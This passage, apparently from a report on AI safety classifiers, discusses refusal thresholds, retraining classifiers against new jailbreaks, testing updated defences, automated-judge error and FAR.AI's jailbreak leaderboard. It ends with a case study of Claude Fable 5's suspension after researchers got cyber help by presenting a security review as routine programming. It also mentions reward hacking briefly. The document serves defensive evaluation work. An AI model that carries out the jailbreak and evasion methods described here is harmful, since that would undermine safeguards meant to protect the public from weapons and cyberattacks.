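With M at 100, a threshold of 0.7 gives the lowest total in the table, 4 × 100 + 100 = 500. The best threshold is 0.5 with M at 1,000 and 0.3 with M at 10,000. A provider can therefore have good reason to block far more harmless questions about dangerous viruses than about ordinary computer crime. People will disagree about M, and the users whose work the classifier blocks have no say in choosing it.

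Sharma and colleagues avoided putting a number on M by setting limits on false alarms first. They tried different combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The false positive rate could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Somebody still has to choose the limits, but this method makes explicit how large an increase in false alarms is acceptable for users.

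A false alarm also does less harm to the user if the system sends the flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, so the provider can set a lower threshold. The first stage of a two-stage system can use a lower threshold for the same reason, because it passes flagged requests to the second stage instead of refusing them. Anthropic's final design passed about 5.5% of production traffic to the second stage and refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the passed requests ended in a refusal.

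Retraining a classifier changes the scores it gives, so a threshold of 0.7 may block a different share of requests afterwards. The developer has to set the threshold again after each update, using harmless requests that the classifier has not trained on. Otherwise, the classifier may seem better at catching attacks only because it now blocks more requests of every kind.

### Updating a classifier on a live service

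Benchmarks show how well a classifier can adapt, but little about how long an update takes inside a company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Sangfor, a Chinese company that sells a safety classifier to other businesses. Under the old process, security staff found an attack, analysts assessed it, other staff labelled examples, and engineers retrained the classifier. This took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat, and the team could handle only three or four a month.

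Sangfor has automated most of this work since April 2026. The new system takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human effort. In its first two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own figures, but they come from a product in use. They suggest that a small classifier can adapt within a day once somebody has confirmed the threat and supplied at least 30 examples.

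When attackers use a new disguise, the system uses a language model to work out how they transform their text and to apply the same transformation to harmful and harmless requests from a stored collection. For a new subject, the model writes harmful requests on that subject along with harmless ones that resemble them. For instance, when a bank reported that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling, the harmless examples included content that discouraged gambling. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless.

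Ming and colleagues found that an existing classifier usually errs in one direction on unfamiliar inputs. It may pass nearly all of them or block nearly all of them, so a batch with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples produces far more mistakes of one kind. Their system gives more weight to whichever class, harmful or harmless, the current classifier is getting wrong. When the team reversed this weighting, the updated classifier performed worse.

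A provider can update its defence only after it learns of the new attack. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to recognise text unlike anything it had seen and to start an update automatically. They had first tested an existing classifier, LlamaGuard, on 100 unsafe prompts. It caught 72% of them in plain English, but between 12% and 50% when the team disguised them using one of three methods. Their own classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against new attacks, compared with four for LlamaGuard.

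Automatic detection works best on disguises that look strange, such as encoded text. Ming and colleagues point out that a harmful request in ordinary words may never trigger it. Sangfor's system partly addresses this by measuring how far each conversation's meaning is from those in the training data, and it alerts staff when at least 30 unusual conversations form a group. A single skilled attacker would not produce such a group, so this system, like Clio, would miss them.

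Other designs can learn without an attack on the provider's own service. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that regularly searches for new research on jailbreaks, such as every week or month, and adds summaries of the techniques to a reference collection. This avoids retraining, but it can't cover unpublished techniques. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier against an automated attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine benchmarks, but this figure doesn't measure how much harmless content it blocked.

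### How an update can fail

An updated classifier may learn to detect the wording of an attack rather than its harmful purpose. If all the poems in its training data contain harmful requests, it may learn to block poetry. It would then refuse a harmless sonnet but allow a harmful request from one of those poems if it were rewritten as a diary entry. The safeguard that OpenAI seems to have introduced in November 2023 had both problems. It refused even harmless questions inside a known jailbreak but let more of the reworded jailbreaks through.

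The usual remedy is to train the classifier on harmless examples with the same surface features as the attacks. For a new disguise, Sangfor's system puts ordinary requests into that disguise, so that the classifier can't rely on style alone. For a new subject, every harmless example is on that subject and close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. If the harmless examples were about cooking or travel instead, the classifier would learn to block the whole subject. The developer can then run two small tests, one with the same harmful requests in a new style and one with harmless requests in the style of the attack.

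An update can also undo an older fix. A classifier trained mainly on new examples may become worse at recognising older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing only a small part of the classifier in each update. After the last update, their classifier had a median F1 score of 85% on older kinds of prompts, compared with 80% for the best version of LlamaGuard. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe prompts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each known type of attack separately, because a new version may perform better overall while becoming much weaker against one type.

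The failure most users notice is a block on legitimate work. In Sharma's tests, refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and the successor team found that its probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did. An average over all users can make the problem look trivial. If a system wrongly refused 0.05% of all requests, and all of those requests came from scientists who sent 1% of the traffic, it would be refusing 5% of the scientists' requests. A provider should measure refusals separately in the fields closest to the update, such as virology after a biology jailbreak or security testing after a cyber one.

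Better rules for harmless content can reduce these refusals and strengthen the defence. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a detailed list of harmless subjects significantly improved their classifiers. One likely reason is that a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep refusals down, so it misses more attacks. If it can tell the two apart, the developer can lower the threshold without blocking more students.

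The update process is itself a target, since attackers can poison the reports that a provider uses for retraining, as *Rapid Poison* demonstrates.

A well-trained classifier can also fail because of a mistake in the software around it, which retraining would not fix. While outsiders were testing Anthropic's early version, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the system had kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after each flag.

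## Testing whether the updated defence holds

A classifier can do well in its own tests and still fail in the product, so developers also have to test the whole updated system. A sensible order is to replay the reported jailbreak, try variants that the developer hasn't used in training, rerun older attacks, measure the effect on harmless requests, and then have experts attack the system. Expert testing comes last because it costs the most and would be wasted on a fix that doesn't stop the original prompt.

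Testers should keep the old version running throughout and send the same prompts to both versions. Otherwise they may credit the fix with an improvement that came from another change to the model. They also need to test the layers both separately and together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product. A test of the complete product is closer to what an attacker would face, but strong outer filters can hide weaknesses in the model itself, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra.

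### Replays, variants and older attacks

In a replay, the tester sends the reported prompt, word for word, to both the old and the updated version. The jailbreak should still work on the old version. If it doesn't, the tester has probably failed to reproduce the conditions in the report, and a refusal from the updated version isn't evidence that the update works.

Replaying a jailbreak once is rarely enough to test a fix, because a model's answers vary. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks that people report to it. Passing this replay test shows little more than that the known text no longer works.

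Variants test whether the fix covers the technique, but they have to be new to the classifier. If a language model wrote the training examples, a test set from the same model with the same instructions will resemble them, and the classifier will look better than it is. It is safer to have a separate team write the test variants, or to keep one whole kind of change, such as translation, out of the training data. RapidResponseBench's altered attacks serve the same purpose. Once the developer has studied the failures on a set of variants and retrained on them, that set is no longer unseen.

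To test the updated defence against older attacks, the developer needs an archive of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues recommend in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that each jailbreak testers find be turned into a reusable template and added to later tests. If the archive held only the exact texts, a defence could block all of them and still fail against the same techniques in new wording.

Results should be reported separately for each family of attack, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. This matters because an attacker needs only one family that works. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 attacks in ten families of 100. Before the update, 40 attacks succeed, including two ciphers. Afterwards, 30 succeed, including 20 ciphers. The overall success rate has fallen from 4% to 3%, but the rate for ciphers has risen from 2% to 20%.

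### Harmless requests

The developer also has to send enough harmless requests through both versions to detect a small change in how many are blocked. If the old version wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests and the new one 0.1%, a test with 10,000 requests would produce about five and ten blocks, a gap that chance could easily explain. With 200,000 requests, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Reading the requests that only the new version blocks also shows which users the update has affected.

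A developer could draw realistic test requests from past conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. Software then labelled the new answers, and OpenAI used the labels to forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. When it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, the simulated rates typically differed from those in real traffic by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI counted unsafe answers from the model alone, but a developer could run the full system and count wrongful refusals instead.

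Such a count would help judge the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how much of the additional blocked activity was harmful. The company acknowledges that the stricter blocking hinders harmless users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

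Scale AI's Fortress benchmark pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. A model that refuses both is probably reacting only to the subject, while one that refuses only the adversarial prompt can tell the two apart. The benchmark covers three areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each model gets an average risk score for its answers to the adversarial prompts and an over-refusal score for its refusals of the harmless ones.

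If an update lowers the risk score and the over-refusal score stays the same, the defence has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If one score falls while the other rises by a similar amount, the developer may only have moved the threshold for refusing. Scale AI's public ranking orders models by the risk score alone and puts the over-refusal score in brackets, so a model that refused everything would come first. The company publishes 500 of the adversarial prompts and keeps the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

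### How an automatic judge can err

A test with thousands of answers needs software to decide which are harmful. Timm and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, give each answer three scores from 0 to 1: how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how many of the harmful details on a prepared list it contained. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it scored at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for details.

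Judges of this kind can misgrade an answer that begins with an apology but then supplies the harmful content, or one that begins with enthusiastic agreement but supplies nothing useful. They can also misgrade an answer that is dangerous but irrelevant, as when someone asks for one kind of attack and gets instructions for another.

To measure the judge's errors, five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 answers by hand, then reviewed every case where the judge's verdict differed from the human label. The judge's verdicts matched the final labels 89% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

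Misses like these can change a result that depends on a threshold, such as FAR.AI's 75% for a universal jailbreak. If the judge's errors fell evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on a share p of the requests would get a recorded rate of

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so if its misses were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The misses can't be quite that even, because the same tests recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, FAR.AI's counts are probably too low, and finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that a defence holds than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11.4% of real jailbreaks.

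The miss rate also depends on the sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team chose about as many recorded failures as successes. Of the 206 answers from these two models that the judge had scored as failures, 58 (28%) were actually jailbreaks. If the judge scored 900 of 1,000 answers as failures and the same proportion were jailbreaks, it would have missed about 250, more than twice the 100 it scored as successes.

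The team checked 100 answers from each of the better-defended models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the review none of the 200 was a jailbreak. This supports the view that jailbreaks of those models are rare, but without any jailbreaks in the sample, nobody can calculate how often the judge would miss one.

The people who labelled the answers were experts in attacking AI models, not in chemistry or biology, and neither they nor the judge checked whether the instructions were correct. Some recorded successes may therefore contain incorrect instructions. Timm and colleagues reply that jailbreaking seems to reduce the most capable models' accuracy only slightly, so nobody should rely on wrong answers as a safeguard.

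A developer testing its own update should also avoid building the judge and the classifier from the same model or written rules, because the same disguise could then fool both. The simplest check is to have people read a random sample of the recorded failures.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four companies' leading models in the same way and published the results as a leaderboard. The team started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and forums. Twenty-three of these carry the harmful request and can work alone, 21 add something such as a persona or a claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

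Testing all of these would have cost far too much, so the team took two samples. They used software to choose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. Both samples covered the 23 core techniques about evenly. All the attacks were static, meaning the team fixed them in advance and did not adapt them to a model's answers.

The requests covered five domains of threat (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber), with 72 requests for each. Half were technical requests whose content is harmful whatever the stated purpose, and half openly expressed a harmful aim. To save money, the team first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least four were tested on 24 more, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were tested on all 72. The first stage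 loses few good jailbreaks, since one with a recorded success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

As a control, the team sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. The jailbreaks therefore caused most of the successes in this test, unlike in Shen's 2023 study, where the model answered 41% of the questions without one.

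| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The totals are a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the models have, because many of the 448 jailbreaks that *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* calls distinct share most of their parts, and one good filter might stop dozens of them.

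The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two samples rose and fell together (a rank correlation of 0.93). A developer can therefore use cheap random search to find the weak points in its defence, then have people test how serious they are.

FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 and the older Grok 4.3 show why an update needs testing in every domain. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Testing only biology would have made the update look completely successful, but the number of universal jailbreaks in the other four domains stayed about the same or went up.

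FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A developer meets it if no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably get its model to give detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other leading developers already use and have described in public. Failing it is good evidence that a defence is weak, but passing it is much less informative. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the leaderboard as a floor and warns that a model with no recorded jailbreaks is not certified secure.

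The leaderboard scores also don't reflect whether a model answers harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains before the model could reply. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent share ranged from none for one set of chemical requests to all for one set in biology. Blocking all of these requests is correct, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin, and the leaderboard doesn't measure how many legitimate chemists and security testers were blocked as a result.

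### What a zero can prove

Finding nothing in 1,000 attempts doesn't mean that nothing is there. If a share p of all the combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same answer by putting the upper bound at about 3/n after n attempts without a success. If a developer tries 100 variants of a jailbreak against an updated defence without success, the upper bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

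The same kind of calculation gives a range for the models that did fail. With 95% confidence, random search found universal jailbreaks at a rate of 5.0% to 8.0% on Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% on Gemini. The ranges don't overlap or come near 0.3%, so luck in choosing the combinations can't explain why Grok ranks below Gemini, or why both rank below the other two.

However, 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so finding no working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with there being as many as 300,000 among the combinations FAR.AI didn't try. The bound is also much weaker for any single technique. Each of the 23 core techniques appeared in only about 43 random attacks, and 43 failures leave an upper bound of almost 7% on its success rate.

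The bound applies only to how often random combinations of these 67 techniques would succeed in an ordinary chat, as scored by this judge. It doesn't cover other techniques, or an attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next prompt. The 500 expert-guided attacks have no comparable bound, because one person chose them and the larger group they represent is unknown.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

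FAR.AI also calculated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by dividing what it spent on random search by the number it found. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok in cybersecurity alone, it was $24.

These are average prices for attackers who want many jailbreaks. FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants just one. This attacker tests each combination on a few requests, drops the poor ones, runs the rest on about 100 requests and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate allows for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. The cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing on any model.

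The two methods can give different results for where a model is weakest. Cybersecurity was the cheapest of Grok's four domains to jailbreak by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, at $206. One likely reason is that many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. Prices from before and after an update are comparable only if the same method is used for both.

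FAR.AI used the rule of three to estimate the figure of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; it did not spend that amount. If at most three combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker should expect to try at least 333 before finding one, and the figure is the estimated cost of those attempts. A lucky attacker could pay far less, and if no combination works, no amount of money would be enough. FAR.AI gives the same bound for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the bound reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one defence.

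*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the evidence when it says that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain, and random search found none for biology. All the prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the time needed to build it and the chance that a provider notices the attempts and closes the account. Timm and colleagues recommend using the prices to compare models, not as the actual costs of an attack.

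### Why experts broke the models that passed

The UK AI Security Institute seems to have got the opposite result for GPT-5.6. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit software flaws, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable.

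Tests of the previous model, GPT-5.5, had similar results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with 1,500 static attacks, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks with many steps.

The findings are compatible because a random search can miss every working jailbreak even when some exist. Finding none only limits how common they could be. If one combination in 100,000 worked, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them 99% of the time. An expert doesn't draw at random, but can use the information each refusal gives about the defence to choose the next attempt.

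The test conditions differed too. FAR.AI sent requests through an ordinary chat connection, with at most a few scripted follow-ups, and did not let the models use tools or work through long tasks. The institute's jailbreaks worked in such tasks, where a defence has to keep recognising the purpose of the work over many steps. By the time OpenAI published its system card on 9 July 2026, it had blocked the specific attacks that the institute reported. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, so it attacked a version that the institute had already helped to repair.

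Defences that pass static tests often fail against attacks adapted to them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which covers an update to the International AI Safety Report, describes layered protections failing in this way. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of the first version of their standard because running them against every model and request would have cost too much, but they expect such attacks to do better against the strongest models.

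A developer needs both static and adaptive tests. Static tests take little enough effort to run after every update, and because the attacks stay the same, they show clearly whether something has become worse. Adaptive tests give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI has tried to automate part of this work, and says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That figure measures only effort, and the institute's experts still found more universal jailbreaks.

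In the institute's rounds of testing, the next search still succeeded after OpenAI blocked the reported attacks. According to Penligent, the institute expected further testing to find similar methods. OpenAI's fixes may have stopped the exact jailbreaks it had seen, but people with enough skill could still get past the overall defence in a few hours.

### Expert time as a measure

If experts always get in eventually, a useful measure of a defence is how long they need. Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's team of testers, reported in December 2025 that its experts had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between some models six months apart, a 42-fold increase. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions a 40-fold difference, presumably from the same comparison, and says that breaking the best-defended models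 now takes longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request.

Resistance to jailbreaks can vary widely between kinds of request. In one comparison Davies described, getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This suggests that resistance comes from work on safeguards for particular subjects, and that developers shouldn't expect a more capable model to be safer without that work.

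Unlike an attack success rate, the time to the first universal jailbreak still distinguishes between defences when all of them eventually fail. For times to be comparable across tests, testers have to hold constant what counts as universal, who attacks, what the attackers know about the defence and what software they may use. Testers should also record failed searches. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", and leaving it out would make the defence look weaker than it is.

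The time a single search takes to find a jailbreak is a noisy measure of a defence's strength. In a rough model where the chance of success is the same in every hour, the search against the second of two equally strong defences has a 1/(1 + k) chance of taking at least k times as long as the search against the first. Luck alone would then produce a rise at least as large as 10 minutes to 7 hours only about 2% of the time, but one at least as large as 5 hours to 7 about 42% of the time, so the smaller rise would be little evidence of an improvement.

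In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is probably the GPT-5.5 jailbreak that Digital Watch describes. The 2025 figure was seven hours, but the comparison doesn't show that defences have stopped improving, because the models and the kinds of harm may differ and attackers' methods also improve. The same report describes the team using its own software to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed, and improvements in such software let experts break an unchanged defence in fewer hours.

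Testers should record the number of prompts and the cost of computing as well as the hours people worked. They could also have the same team attack an old model alongside the new one. If breaking the old model takes half as long as it did the previous year, the attackers have become faster, and the developer can allow for this when judging the new model. Testers who have attacked an earlier version start with an advantage. This is realistic because real attackers also learn from one version to the next.

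Some of the times the institute publishes measure a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute was testing a version without the public product's protections against cyberattacks. The result shows how much harm a successful jailbreak of that model might enable, but it doesn't belong on a chart of how long jailbreaks take to find.

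### Why different tests do not form a trend

Published scores from different years may not be directly comparable. The oldest figure below is from the institute's tests in May 2024, covered in Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, and the newest is from the tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

| Date | What the figure counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
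| May 2024 | Harmful questions that four unnamed models answered under fairly simple attacks | 98–100% | Engadget |
| December 2025 | Prompt injection attacks that succeeded within ten attempts | about 50% | Help Net Security |
| July 2026 | Random combinations that were universal jailbreaks of one of four models | 0–6.3% | Timm and colleagues |
| December 2026 | Prompt injection attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts | 2.3–94.3% | iAfrica |

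The 2024 figure is a share of questions and the July 2026 figure is a share of attacks, so the steep drop across the first three rows does not by itself show that attacks became less successful. An attack that drew answers to 70% of FAR.AI's requests would count as a failure in the July 2026 row, although it would have looked very successful by the 2024 measure. Two of the rows concern prompt injection, which is a different problem.

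Even the two rows on prompt injection aren't directly comparable, because they allow different numbers of attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that was breached half the time within 10 attempts would be breached about 65% of the time within 15, with no change in its defence.

Gray Swan's tracker runs the same tests on many models, so it is better suited to comparing models at a given time. It covers 17 benchmarks, and the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. A model's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, or gaming a task's score instead of doing the task, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest listed rates for prompt injection.

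The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. iAfrica gives no rates for this, but the finding suggests that a developer who tests an update with only one attempt per request will overestimate how well the defence holds.

Developers also change their own tests. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged two earlier categories, hate and harassment, into one. It had already introduced harder prompts because its models were getting nearly perfect scores on the older ones. OpenAI ran the new tests on previous models so that readers could compare them, but it warns against comparing the results with scores published elsewhere because its policies, graders and data have all changed. A lower score could result from a harder test even if the model is no weaker.

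Rankings from different tests can still support one another. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026), by F5, which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on the company's security index in August. This agrees with FAR.AI's results, although F5's index combines jailbreaks with prompt injection.

The agreement applies only to those versions. In a later table, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31 points, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 92.30. The one-point gap may mean nothing, but Grok was last in an earlier edition, so either the models have improved a great deal or they have benefited from a change in the test. To find out which, F5 would have to run Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 on the same set of attacks, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

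## A complete case: the suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, took it offline on 12 June after the US government restricted its use, and brought it back on 1 July with a new safety classifier. A single reported jailbreak led to the suspension, so outsiders can follow the case from the jailbreak's discovery to the fix. Much of the public account comes from unnamed people at Anthropic or in the government, and the two sides contradict each other on several points.

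### The release and Pliny's claim

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore added classifiers to Fable 5. When they detect a cyber request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. Anthropic reported in the system card that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A jailbreak that got past the classifiers could give an attacker some of the cyber capabilities that Mythos 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

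In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Internal and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The safeguards also led to more refusals for users from the first day. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, warned developers that refusal rates were "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models.

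President Trump had just signed an executive order on advanced AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework under which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the order's first test case. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. The two sides don't seem to have agreed on what would happen if somebody found a jailbreak after the launch.

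Within two days of the release, Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the demonstrated method "does not bypass the core safety classifiers that prevent harmful outputs", according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that summarises SecurityWeek's coverage. They could both be right, because a prompt can overcome the model's refusal training and get an answer that the classifiers were not set to block. 0DIN's 11 working jailbreaks make it plausible that Pliny also had one, but they don't show how much Pliny's method unlocked, and no independent tester seems to have established that.

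### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the suspension. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Anthropic later gave the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist, for an outside opinion.

By her account, reported by Kahn (2026) in Fortune, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused when they openly asked for a security review, but complied when they presented the task as routine programming. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to look for flaws to exploit. CyberScoop adds that the researchers also gave code to Mythos and an Opus model for comparison.

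Anthropic changed its own description slightly. On 12 June it mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Such code is a step closer to an attack, though Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration.

Discovery worked well here. A partner with a legitimate reason to test the model found the technique within about two days of release, and no public account mentions an attacker using it first. It is less reassuring that testers missed such a simple technique in thousands of hours of testing, perhaps because they were looking mainly for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow ones.

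According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the report then reached the government almost by accident. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that the cyber abilities of all the leading models concerned him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share the report and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

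It is unclear what the other companies told officials. Fox Business reports that they had also found a workaround, but Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Telling a government about a jailbreak in confidence is different from publishing it, and may be right to do immediately if the jailbreak poses a serious national security threat. But Amazon, Anthropic and the government had not agreed on a time for a fix, and had no rule about when to tell officials of a finding. Officials therefore had to respond to a jailbreak that nobody had rated.

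### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's side says officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump had approved the restrictions.

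Under the letter quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed an individual licence before making Fable or Mythos available in any other country, or to any foreign person "wherever located". US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

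The suspension stopped this one jailbreak technique within hours, but it also stopped every legitimate use of Fable 5. Vetted organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to it too, although they did not need a jailbreak to use its cyber abilities.

Another concern, about Chinese access, may explain why the order included Mythos 5. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports fears that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos, but Semafor could not establish which one or how. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the National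 Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

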